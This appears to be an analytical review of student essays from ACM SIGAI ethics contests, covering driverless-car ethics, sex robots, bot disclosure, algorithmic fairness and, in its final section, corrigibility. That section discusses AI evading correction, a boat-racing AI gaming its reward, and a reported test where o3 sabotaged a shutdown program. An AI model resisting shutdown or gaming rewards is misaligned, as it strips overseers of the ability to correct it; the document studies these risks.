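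### Individual and collective morality in machines

Joseph Blass wrote about how autonomous systems should balance the moral needs and desires of individuals against those of society. SIGAI's call included a headline about the standard example, whether a driverless car should hit a pedestrian to save its owner. In surveys that Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan published in 2016, most people approved of cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save several pedestrians. They wanted other people to buy such cars, but preferred to ride in one that protected its passengers.

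A government could require the impartial design, but people who dislike a machine's ethics can decline to use it, and then even the best moral program does no good. *The Moral Psychology of AI and the Ethical Opt-Out* calls this the "Ethical Opt-Out".

As an invented example, suppose that over the same distance human drivers would kill 100 people, driverless cars that favor their passengers would kill 12, and impartial ones would kill 10. If everyone accepted the cars that favor passengers, but one person in ten refused the impartial ones and kept driving, the impartial design would lead to 19 deaths instead of 12. It would lead to fewer deaths only if fewer than one person in 45 refused. This result assumes that both designs are far safer than human drivers and differ only in rare emergencies.

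Another possibility is to let each owner choose the car's ethical settings. Lin (2014) rejects this idea in *Here's a Terrible Idea*. One good reason to reject it is that owners would be choosing for pedestrians, who bear much of the risk and have no say. The law could let owners choose within limits, for example by allowing a car to give its passengers' safety some extra weight but never to endanger a crowd to protect them. That would keep some reluctant buyers, though nobody knows how many.

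The opt-out also constrains designers only where people can refuse to use the system. A patient whose hospital uses software to decide who gets a bed first cannot choose a rival program. The designer can follow the collective preference without risking the loss of users, so the individual needs other protection, such as a right of appeal.

### Sex robots

Christian Wagner, a recent graduate of the University of Southern California, wrote about sex robots, whose users may become deeply attached to them even though the robots cannot return the feeling. *Sexbots* (Wagner, 2018) classes them as social robots, which engineers design to interact with people emotionally. People already become attached to simpler robots. Soldiers have held funerals for bomb-disposal robots, and in one survey about two-thirds of Roomba owners had named their robot vacuum cleaner. Wagner reasons that if people grow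 fond of a vacuum cleaner that does almost nothing to encourage them, a robot built to win affection will have a far stronger effect.

Its manufacturer could use that power to sell things. A robot might threaten to end the relationship unless its owner bought an accessory, or the company might charge for new vocabulary the way game companies charge for extra levels. Wagner notes that the phone game Candy Crush was already making $800,000 a day.

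This part of the essay has held up well, although the evidence comes from software rather than physical robots. Replika, a companion chatbot, sold romantic features by subscription. When its maker removed erotic conversation in February 2023, many users described something like grief, and the company soon restored it for existing customers. The episode shows how much a company can affect people by changing a product they are attached to, although nobody was extorting them. Wilson's remedy of labeling bots would not have helped, because Replika's users knew they were talking to a machine.

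Wagner's second argument is that sex robots could make people more violent. He admits there is little direct evidence, so he reasons from research on pornography. Some researchers find that pornography improves couples' communication, while others link it to aggression. One study of young people found that those who deliberately viewed violent pornography were about six times as likely to report sexually aggressive behavior. Since robots are more engaging than pictures, Wagner expects proportionally greater effects.

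The sixfold difference does not show that the pornography caused the aggression, because aggressive people may seek it out. Wagner concedes this but asserts that such material still makes their tendencies worse. Extending the claim from pictures to robots is also a guess, because a more engaging experience might strengthen a desire or satisfy it. The Foundation for Responsible Robotics' report *Our Sexual Future with Robots*, published in the same month of 2017 that SIGAI announced the winners, leaves open whether the robots would reduce sex crimes or increase isolation. In *Robots, Ethics, and Intimacy*, Borenstein and Arkin call for scientific research into intimate relationships with robots. That research would be a better basis for a ban or a permit than the pornography literature.

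Wagner also rejects the claim that sex robots would reduce slavery and prostitution. He writes that a robot cost about 10,000 dollars, while Islamic State fighters sold girls for as little as 124 dollars. But he compares only purchase prices. A brothel could spread the price of a robot over many customers, which at a thousand visits would be 10 dollars per visit, excluding repairs.

He is right that if some of sex workers' customers switched to robots, demand would fall, prices would drop and sex workers would lose income. He adds that lower prices would make prostitution more accessible, but here prices would fall only because fewer people were buying, so the total amount of prostitution should shrink.

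He does see real value in the robots for people whose disabilities prevent sexual relationships, provided someone controls their use. But he says that making the robots widely available for the sake of this group would be like giving morphine for a headache.

Wagner predicts a lot of harm but asks for little to prevent it. He wants companies to weigh the danger to the public and people with technical knowledge to educate everyone else. Education is a weak defense, because people become attached to the machine even when they know what it is. A rule forbidding robots to ask their owners for money would directly address his best argument, without requiring anyone to settle the debate over pornography's effects.

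### Automation and human abilities

Jack Bandy wrote about automation that weakens the creativity, learning and attention of people who use it willingly. He calls this technology "anti-human" in his title, which also includes the words "moderation" and "symbiosis", so his aim is to find a better way of living with it.

An experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), supports both the worry and the hope. Nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey practiced mathematics with GPT-4, with a version of it that gave teacher-designed hints, or with no AI. Students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better than the group without AI during practice, but 17% worse on an exam they took without help. Many had simply asked the chatbot for the answers. The version with hints improved practice scores by 127% and largely avoided the drop in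 exam scores.

Students who never learn the mathematics can't tell when a chatbot has made a mistake, and the ordinary chatbot in the experiment often made them. This is a reply to the obvious objection to Bandy's worry, which is that every labor-saving tool weakens some skill and the loss matters only if people still need that skill, as few adults miss long division. Better design didn't make the chatbot good for teaching either. Students who had used the hints scored much higher in practice, but they did about as well on the exam as those who had used no AI.

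## The second round, 2018–2019

On 22 September 2018 SIGAI announced another contest. In the first round students had chosen a pressing issue themselves, but this time ACM SIGAI (2018) suggested two questions about what requirements, if any, AI systems should have to meet. One was whether systems that interact with people "who may or may not know that they are interacting with a machine" should have to disclose what they are. The other was whether decisions that AI systems make should have to be transparent when they directly affect people. Entrants could answer either or both, or another question in the same area.

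### The new questions and rules

SIGAI illustrated the first question with Google Duplex, a program that phones businesses to make bookings. When Google demonstrated it in May 2018, it said "um" like a person and did not tell the people it called that it was a program. Another example was a chatbot that had advertised a film by posing as a woman on a dating app.

For the second question, SIGAI gave parole and foster care as examples. It linked to a ProPublica investigation of COMPAS, software that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and to an article about a tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that scores reports of child neglect. In both cases an official decides after seeing the score, although SIGAI described such systems as "making decisions".

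SIGAI added questions about who is responsible for training and maintaining a system, how to educate people about these issues, and what governments, industries and organizations can do. It also asked how to handle differences between cultures, citing an essay by Joi Ito on why Westerners fear robots and the Japanese do not. The background reading now included ACM's revised code of ethics, which sets out duties for individual practitioners.

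Eligibility, length and judging criteria stayed the same. The panel grew from ten judges to seventeen, eight of them from the first round. The new judges included Emanuelle Burton, a scholar of religion and literature, and Roman Yampolskiy, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI. Apparently none of the new judges was a lawyer. Seven researchers offered conversations, up from five. Joanna Bryson, Iyad Rahwan, Francesca Rossi and Toby Walsh joined the list, and Stuart Russell and Michael Wooldridge left it.

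Mattei's *2018 ACM SIGAI Student Essay Contest on Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2018), the newsletter version of the call, gives a deadline of 10 January 2019. On 14 January, ACM SIGAI sent the call out again with a new deadline of 15 February.

### Eighteen entries

SIGAI received 18 submissions and chose eight winners, according to Koenig and colleagues in the group's next annual report. There were almost as many judges as entries, so the judges' workload can't have been heavy. Because nearly half the entries won, a prize shows that the judges thought an essay was good, but not that it beat a large field.

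Twelve students wrote the eight winning essays, three of which had more than one author. AI Matters published three of the winning essays in *Volume 5, Issue 2* (2019) and another three in the September issue. McGovern and Leite (2019), in *Welcome to AI Matters 5(3)*, confirm that winners again received either money or a conversation as a prize.

Four of the eight winning essays deal with fair or accountable decisions. Three are discussed below, and the fourth is Grace McFassel's "Embedding Ethics: Design of Fair AI Systems". Gage Garcia wrote about AI education as a requirement for a strong democracy, and Alexander Hilton wrote about society's responsibility to inform, educate and regulate. Annie Zhou, in *The intersection of ethics and AI* (2019), called for ethical values to guide the development and use of AI. Companies and professional bodies had already published many lists of such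 values, and SIGAI cited several in its call. The harder task was therefore deciding what to do when the values conflict. The eighth essay, by three students in Hong Kong, is about whether people will be able to switch off advanced AI.

Koenig and colleagues wrote that SIGAI intended to hold a third contest later in 2019. Whether it did so is unclear.

### Telling people that they are talking to a machine

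No winning title is about machines that pass for people, although SIGAI had pointed entrants to a proposal on the subject, Toby Walsh's "Turing's Red Flag", published in ACM's magazine in July 2016. The name refers to Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation, and to a British law of 1865 that required someone with a red flag to walk ahead of a motor vehicle. Walsh proposed that designers make autonomous systems unlikely to be mistaken for anything else, and that the systems identify themselves at the start of any interaction. The rule would cover self-driving cars as well as chatbots, since other drivers might want to know that no person is at the wheel.

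Disclosing that a chatbot is a machine can cost a company sales. In an experiment that Xueming Luo and colleagues published in 2019, a chatbot phoned customers of a financial company to offer loans. When it did not disclose that it was a chatbot, it sold about as well as the company's skilled staff. When it disclosed this at the start, sales fell by about 80%. Customers may have been rejecting a good service out of prejudice or using information they were entitled to. Either way, few companies will volunteer to lose that many sales, so a voluntary code would probably fail where it mattered most.

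California passed a much narrower rule than Walsh's. Governor Jerry Brown signed its bot law six days after SIGAI posted the call, and it took effect in July 2019. It prohibits using a bot online to mislead people about its artificial identity with the aim of deceiving them to make a sale or influence their vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. The law applies only online, so it would not have covered Duplex's phone calls, and a prosecutor has to prove an intent to deceive. Since January 2026, a second California law has required companion chatbots to disclose that they are artificial if a reasonable user might think otherwise.

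The European Union's AI Act comes closer to Walsh's proposal. Since 2 August 2026, providers of systems that interact directly with people have had to design them so that people are told, by the first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with AI. The duty applies without proof of deceit, but not where the use of AI would be obvious to a reasonably observant person, nor to some law enforcement uses. Unlike Walsh's rule, the Act lets a machine sound exactly like a person as long as people are told it is a machine. That seems a reasonable compromise for a booking service, though a listener who misses the first sentence of a call may never find out that the voice is AI.

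### What makes a decision fair

Michelle Seng Ah Lee, then at Oxford, took up the second question. *Context-conscious fairness in using machine learning to make decisions* (Lee, 2019) uses the example of a bank that relies on software to decide who gets a loan. Lee examines three definitions of fairness and finds fault with each.

Demographic parity requires the bank to approve the same share of applicants from each group. If Ŷ = 1 means the bank approves the loan and A is the applicant's group, the condition is P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1). Lee objects that incomes differ between groups and income affects who can repay. Equalized opportunity imposes the same condition, but only among people who would repay. Here Lee objects that past discrimination may have influenced who can repay. Counterfactual fairness requires the bank to make the same decision it would have made had the applicant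 belonged to another group. To test that, the bank would have to know how race had affected the applicant's education, job and neighborhood.

An invented example shows how the definitions conflict. Suppose that in both groups, 90% of applicants with good scores and 50% of those with poor scores repay their loans. The bank lends only to applicants with good scores. Each group has 1,000 applicants, and 800 in group A have good scores, compared with 400 in group B.

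| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants approved | 800 | 400 |
| Applicants who would repay | 820 | 660 |
| Would repay and get a loan | 720 (88%) | 360 (55%) |

The scores mean the same thing in both groups, a property called calibration, yet the bank violates both demographic parity and equalized opportunity. To give group B's reliable borrowers the same 88% chance, it would have to make about 440 more loans to people with poor scores. About 220 of those borrowers would default, which would hurt them as well as the bank.

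Lee proposes that the bank compare several models, from simple to complex, and measure two trade-offs. The first is between the overall benefit, such as more people getting credit, and the harm to minority applicants. The second is between a model's accuracy and how easily people can understand it. The bank then picks the balance that suits the case.

This would at least make the bank see what it was choosing. But the bank makes the choice, and it profits from accuracy while rejected applicants bear the harm. That harm is also hard to measure because, as Lee points out, nobody knows whether rejected applicants would have repaid their loans. Lee also worries that biased data exaggerate the risk of lending to minorities. Where they do, there may be no trade-off, because correcting the error would make the model both fairer and more accurate. Lee's later Cambridge thesis, *Context-conscious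 fairness throughout the machine learning lifecycle*, develops the essay's theme.

In *The Scales of (Algorithmic) Justice* (Sun and Gerchick, 2019), Matthew Sun and Marissa Gerchick of Stanford found the same conflict in American courts. They explain that COMPAS scores were calibrated for defendants in Broward County, Florida, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at the same rate. But among defendants who did not reoffend, ProPublica found that the software had rated about 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Critics said the Allegheny tool discriminated against Black families because it counted earlier calls to the authorities, and people report Black families more often. Other researchers found that white children were less likely to be suffering maltreatment than Black children with the same score, which suggests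 a bias against white families.

Sun and Gerchick argue that this confusion makes discrimination hard to prove. Under the Constitution, a person challenging a seemingly neutral policy must show that officials intended to discriminate, and the Supreme Court held in 1979 that foreseeing the harm is not enough. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers programs with federal funding, seems more promising because it has supported claims based on unequal effects alone. But an agency could reply that every alternative is unfair by some other measure, or that accuracy is a legitimate reason for using the tool. If the agency can equalize the results only by considering race, doing so might break the law.

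The analysis omits the biggest obstacle, the Supreme Court's ruling in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals cannot sue under Title VI over unequal effects. Most of the people Sun and Gerchick have in mind could therefore only complain to a federal agency. A lawyer on the panel would probably have noticed the omission. The ruling strengthens their conclusion that the courts will not solve the problem. The route through the agencies has also narrowed since then, because the Justice Department removed unequal effects from its own Title VI rules in December 2025.

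They would require public agencies to file written answers to a list of questions before adopting an algorithm: what it is for, who will evaluate it, which alternatives the agency considered and what it gave up by choosing this one. That would help with one of the obstacles they describe, because people who challenge a tool usually lack the documents to show that a less discriminatory one existed. They suggest that a technology team at the Government Accountability Office could review the filings, but that office audits and advises and cannot stop a county from adopting an algorithm.

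Narayanan (2025), in *What if algorithmic fairness is a category error?*, objects to the whole debate over definitions. He argues that an algorithm's statistical properties have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. One judge may respond to a high score with jail and another with a reminder of the court date, so the same false alarm could lead to months of detention for one defendant and no penalty for another. This objection counts more against Lee's method than against Sun and Gerchick's, because Sun and Gerchick also ask how officials will use the results.

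### Who answers for a mistake

In *Beyond Transparency*, Berscheid and Roewer-Despres (2019) argue that an explanation is little use to people who cannot act on it. They want anyone significantly affected by an AI decision to know that AI was involved and to be able to appeal. They also distinguish decisions that AI makes from those it only assists, and would count a decision as made by AI if the human reviewer always defers to the system.

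They propose two documents for systems in high-impact areas such as health, finance and justice. The developer files the first, which covers the system's purpose, testing, bias checks, known limits and data source. An expert body must approve it. The client, such as a hospital or court, then files the second, which explains where it will use the system, how it will tell people, how they can appeal and who is responsible for each part of the decision. If the client's use falls outside what the developer tested, the experts refuse permission.

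This is the most practical of the winning proposals because it gives both sides a reason to talk before anything goes wrong. It also addresses a difficulty described in *If transparency is the solution, are we really addressing the problems*, that it is hard to tell who is responsible when public bodies and private companies build a system together.

But Berscheid and Roewer-Despres are too confident that it would have stopped COMPAS. They say the developer would have had to report the bias, which would have made the system "undeployable". But the developer could have truthfully reported that its scores were calibrated, and the experts would have needed an agreed definition of fairness, which Lee says does not exist. Berscheid and Roewer-Despres also misread ProPublica's figures when they write that COMPAS was about 20% accurate at identifying violent reoffenders. ProPublica found that 20%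 of the people COMPAS *predicted* would commit violent crimes went on to do so, which does not show what share of violent reoffenders COMPAS identified.

The EU's AI Act similarly divides responsibility between the providers who develop high-risk systems and the organizations that deploy them. Providers must document and test these systems, and deployers must tell people when such a system makes or assists a decision about them. But for most high-risk systems, the provider checks its own compliance, whereas the students wanted outside experts to approve every one. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them to December 2027.

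*Continuous Subject-in-the-Loop Integration* (2020), by the same two students, examined how AI development could center on marginalized people. Their earlier essay had not specified the details of the appeal process, which largely determine whether it helps such people at all.

### Machines that accept correction

Lo, Woo and Ng (2019) chose their own question for *The Necessary Roadblock to Artificial General Intelligence*. They argue that corrigibility is one of the most urgent problems in AI safety. A system is corrigible if people can interrupt, change or stop it even when that conflicts with its goal. Such a machine must tolerate correction, not deceive or manipulate people to avoid correction, repair or report faults in its safety mechanisms, and build the same mechanisms into any new machine it creates.

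The obvious solution, rewarding a machine for letting people switch it off, can create the wrong incentives. If the reward is smaller than the value of finishing the task, the machine still has a reason to resist, and if it is larger, the machine has a reason to switch itself off to get the reward. Designers could try to make the machine exactly indifferent, but then it has no reason to keep the switch working or give one to its successors.

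Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested making the machine uncertain about what people want. Suppose a robot estimates that an action has a 60% chance of gaining its owner 10 points and a 40% chance of losing them 10. If it acts at once, the expected gain is 2 points. If it first gives an owner who knows whether the action is good the chance to switch it off, the expected gain is 6, because the owner keeps the gain and avoids the loss. Waiting is still better as long as the owner is wrong less than 40% of the time. A robot that is certain the action is good gains nothing by waiting.

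Lo and colleagues reply, fairly, that a very uncertain machine would struggle to do its job, and that the method fails if its designers describe the possible goals wrongly. They also cite a boat-racing game in which an AI collected points endlessly instead of finishing the race. But that AI was efficiently pursuing the wrong goal with no uncertainty about it, which is a reason to want more uncertainty.

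They suggest building more tests of corrigibility and designing machines that do not always pick the highest-scoring action. One such design chooses at random from a top share of the available actions, such as the best tenth. This makes extreme behavior less likely but gives the machine no reason to protect its off switch.

In 2019 the authors had to rely on imagined surgical robots and drones, and they conceded that people could easily stop existing systems. Researchers have since observed a mild version of the problem. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit, gave OpenAI's o3 model math problems and told it to allow itself to be shut down. In 7 of 100 runs, the model sabotaged the shutdown program anyway. The test was in a controlled setting and the model could not have kept itself running for long, but it understood the instruction and was able to disobey it.
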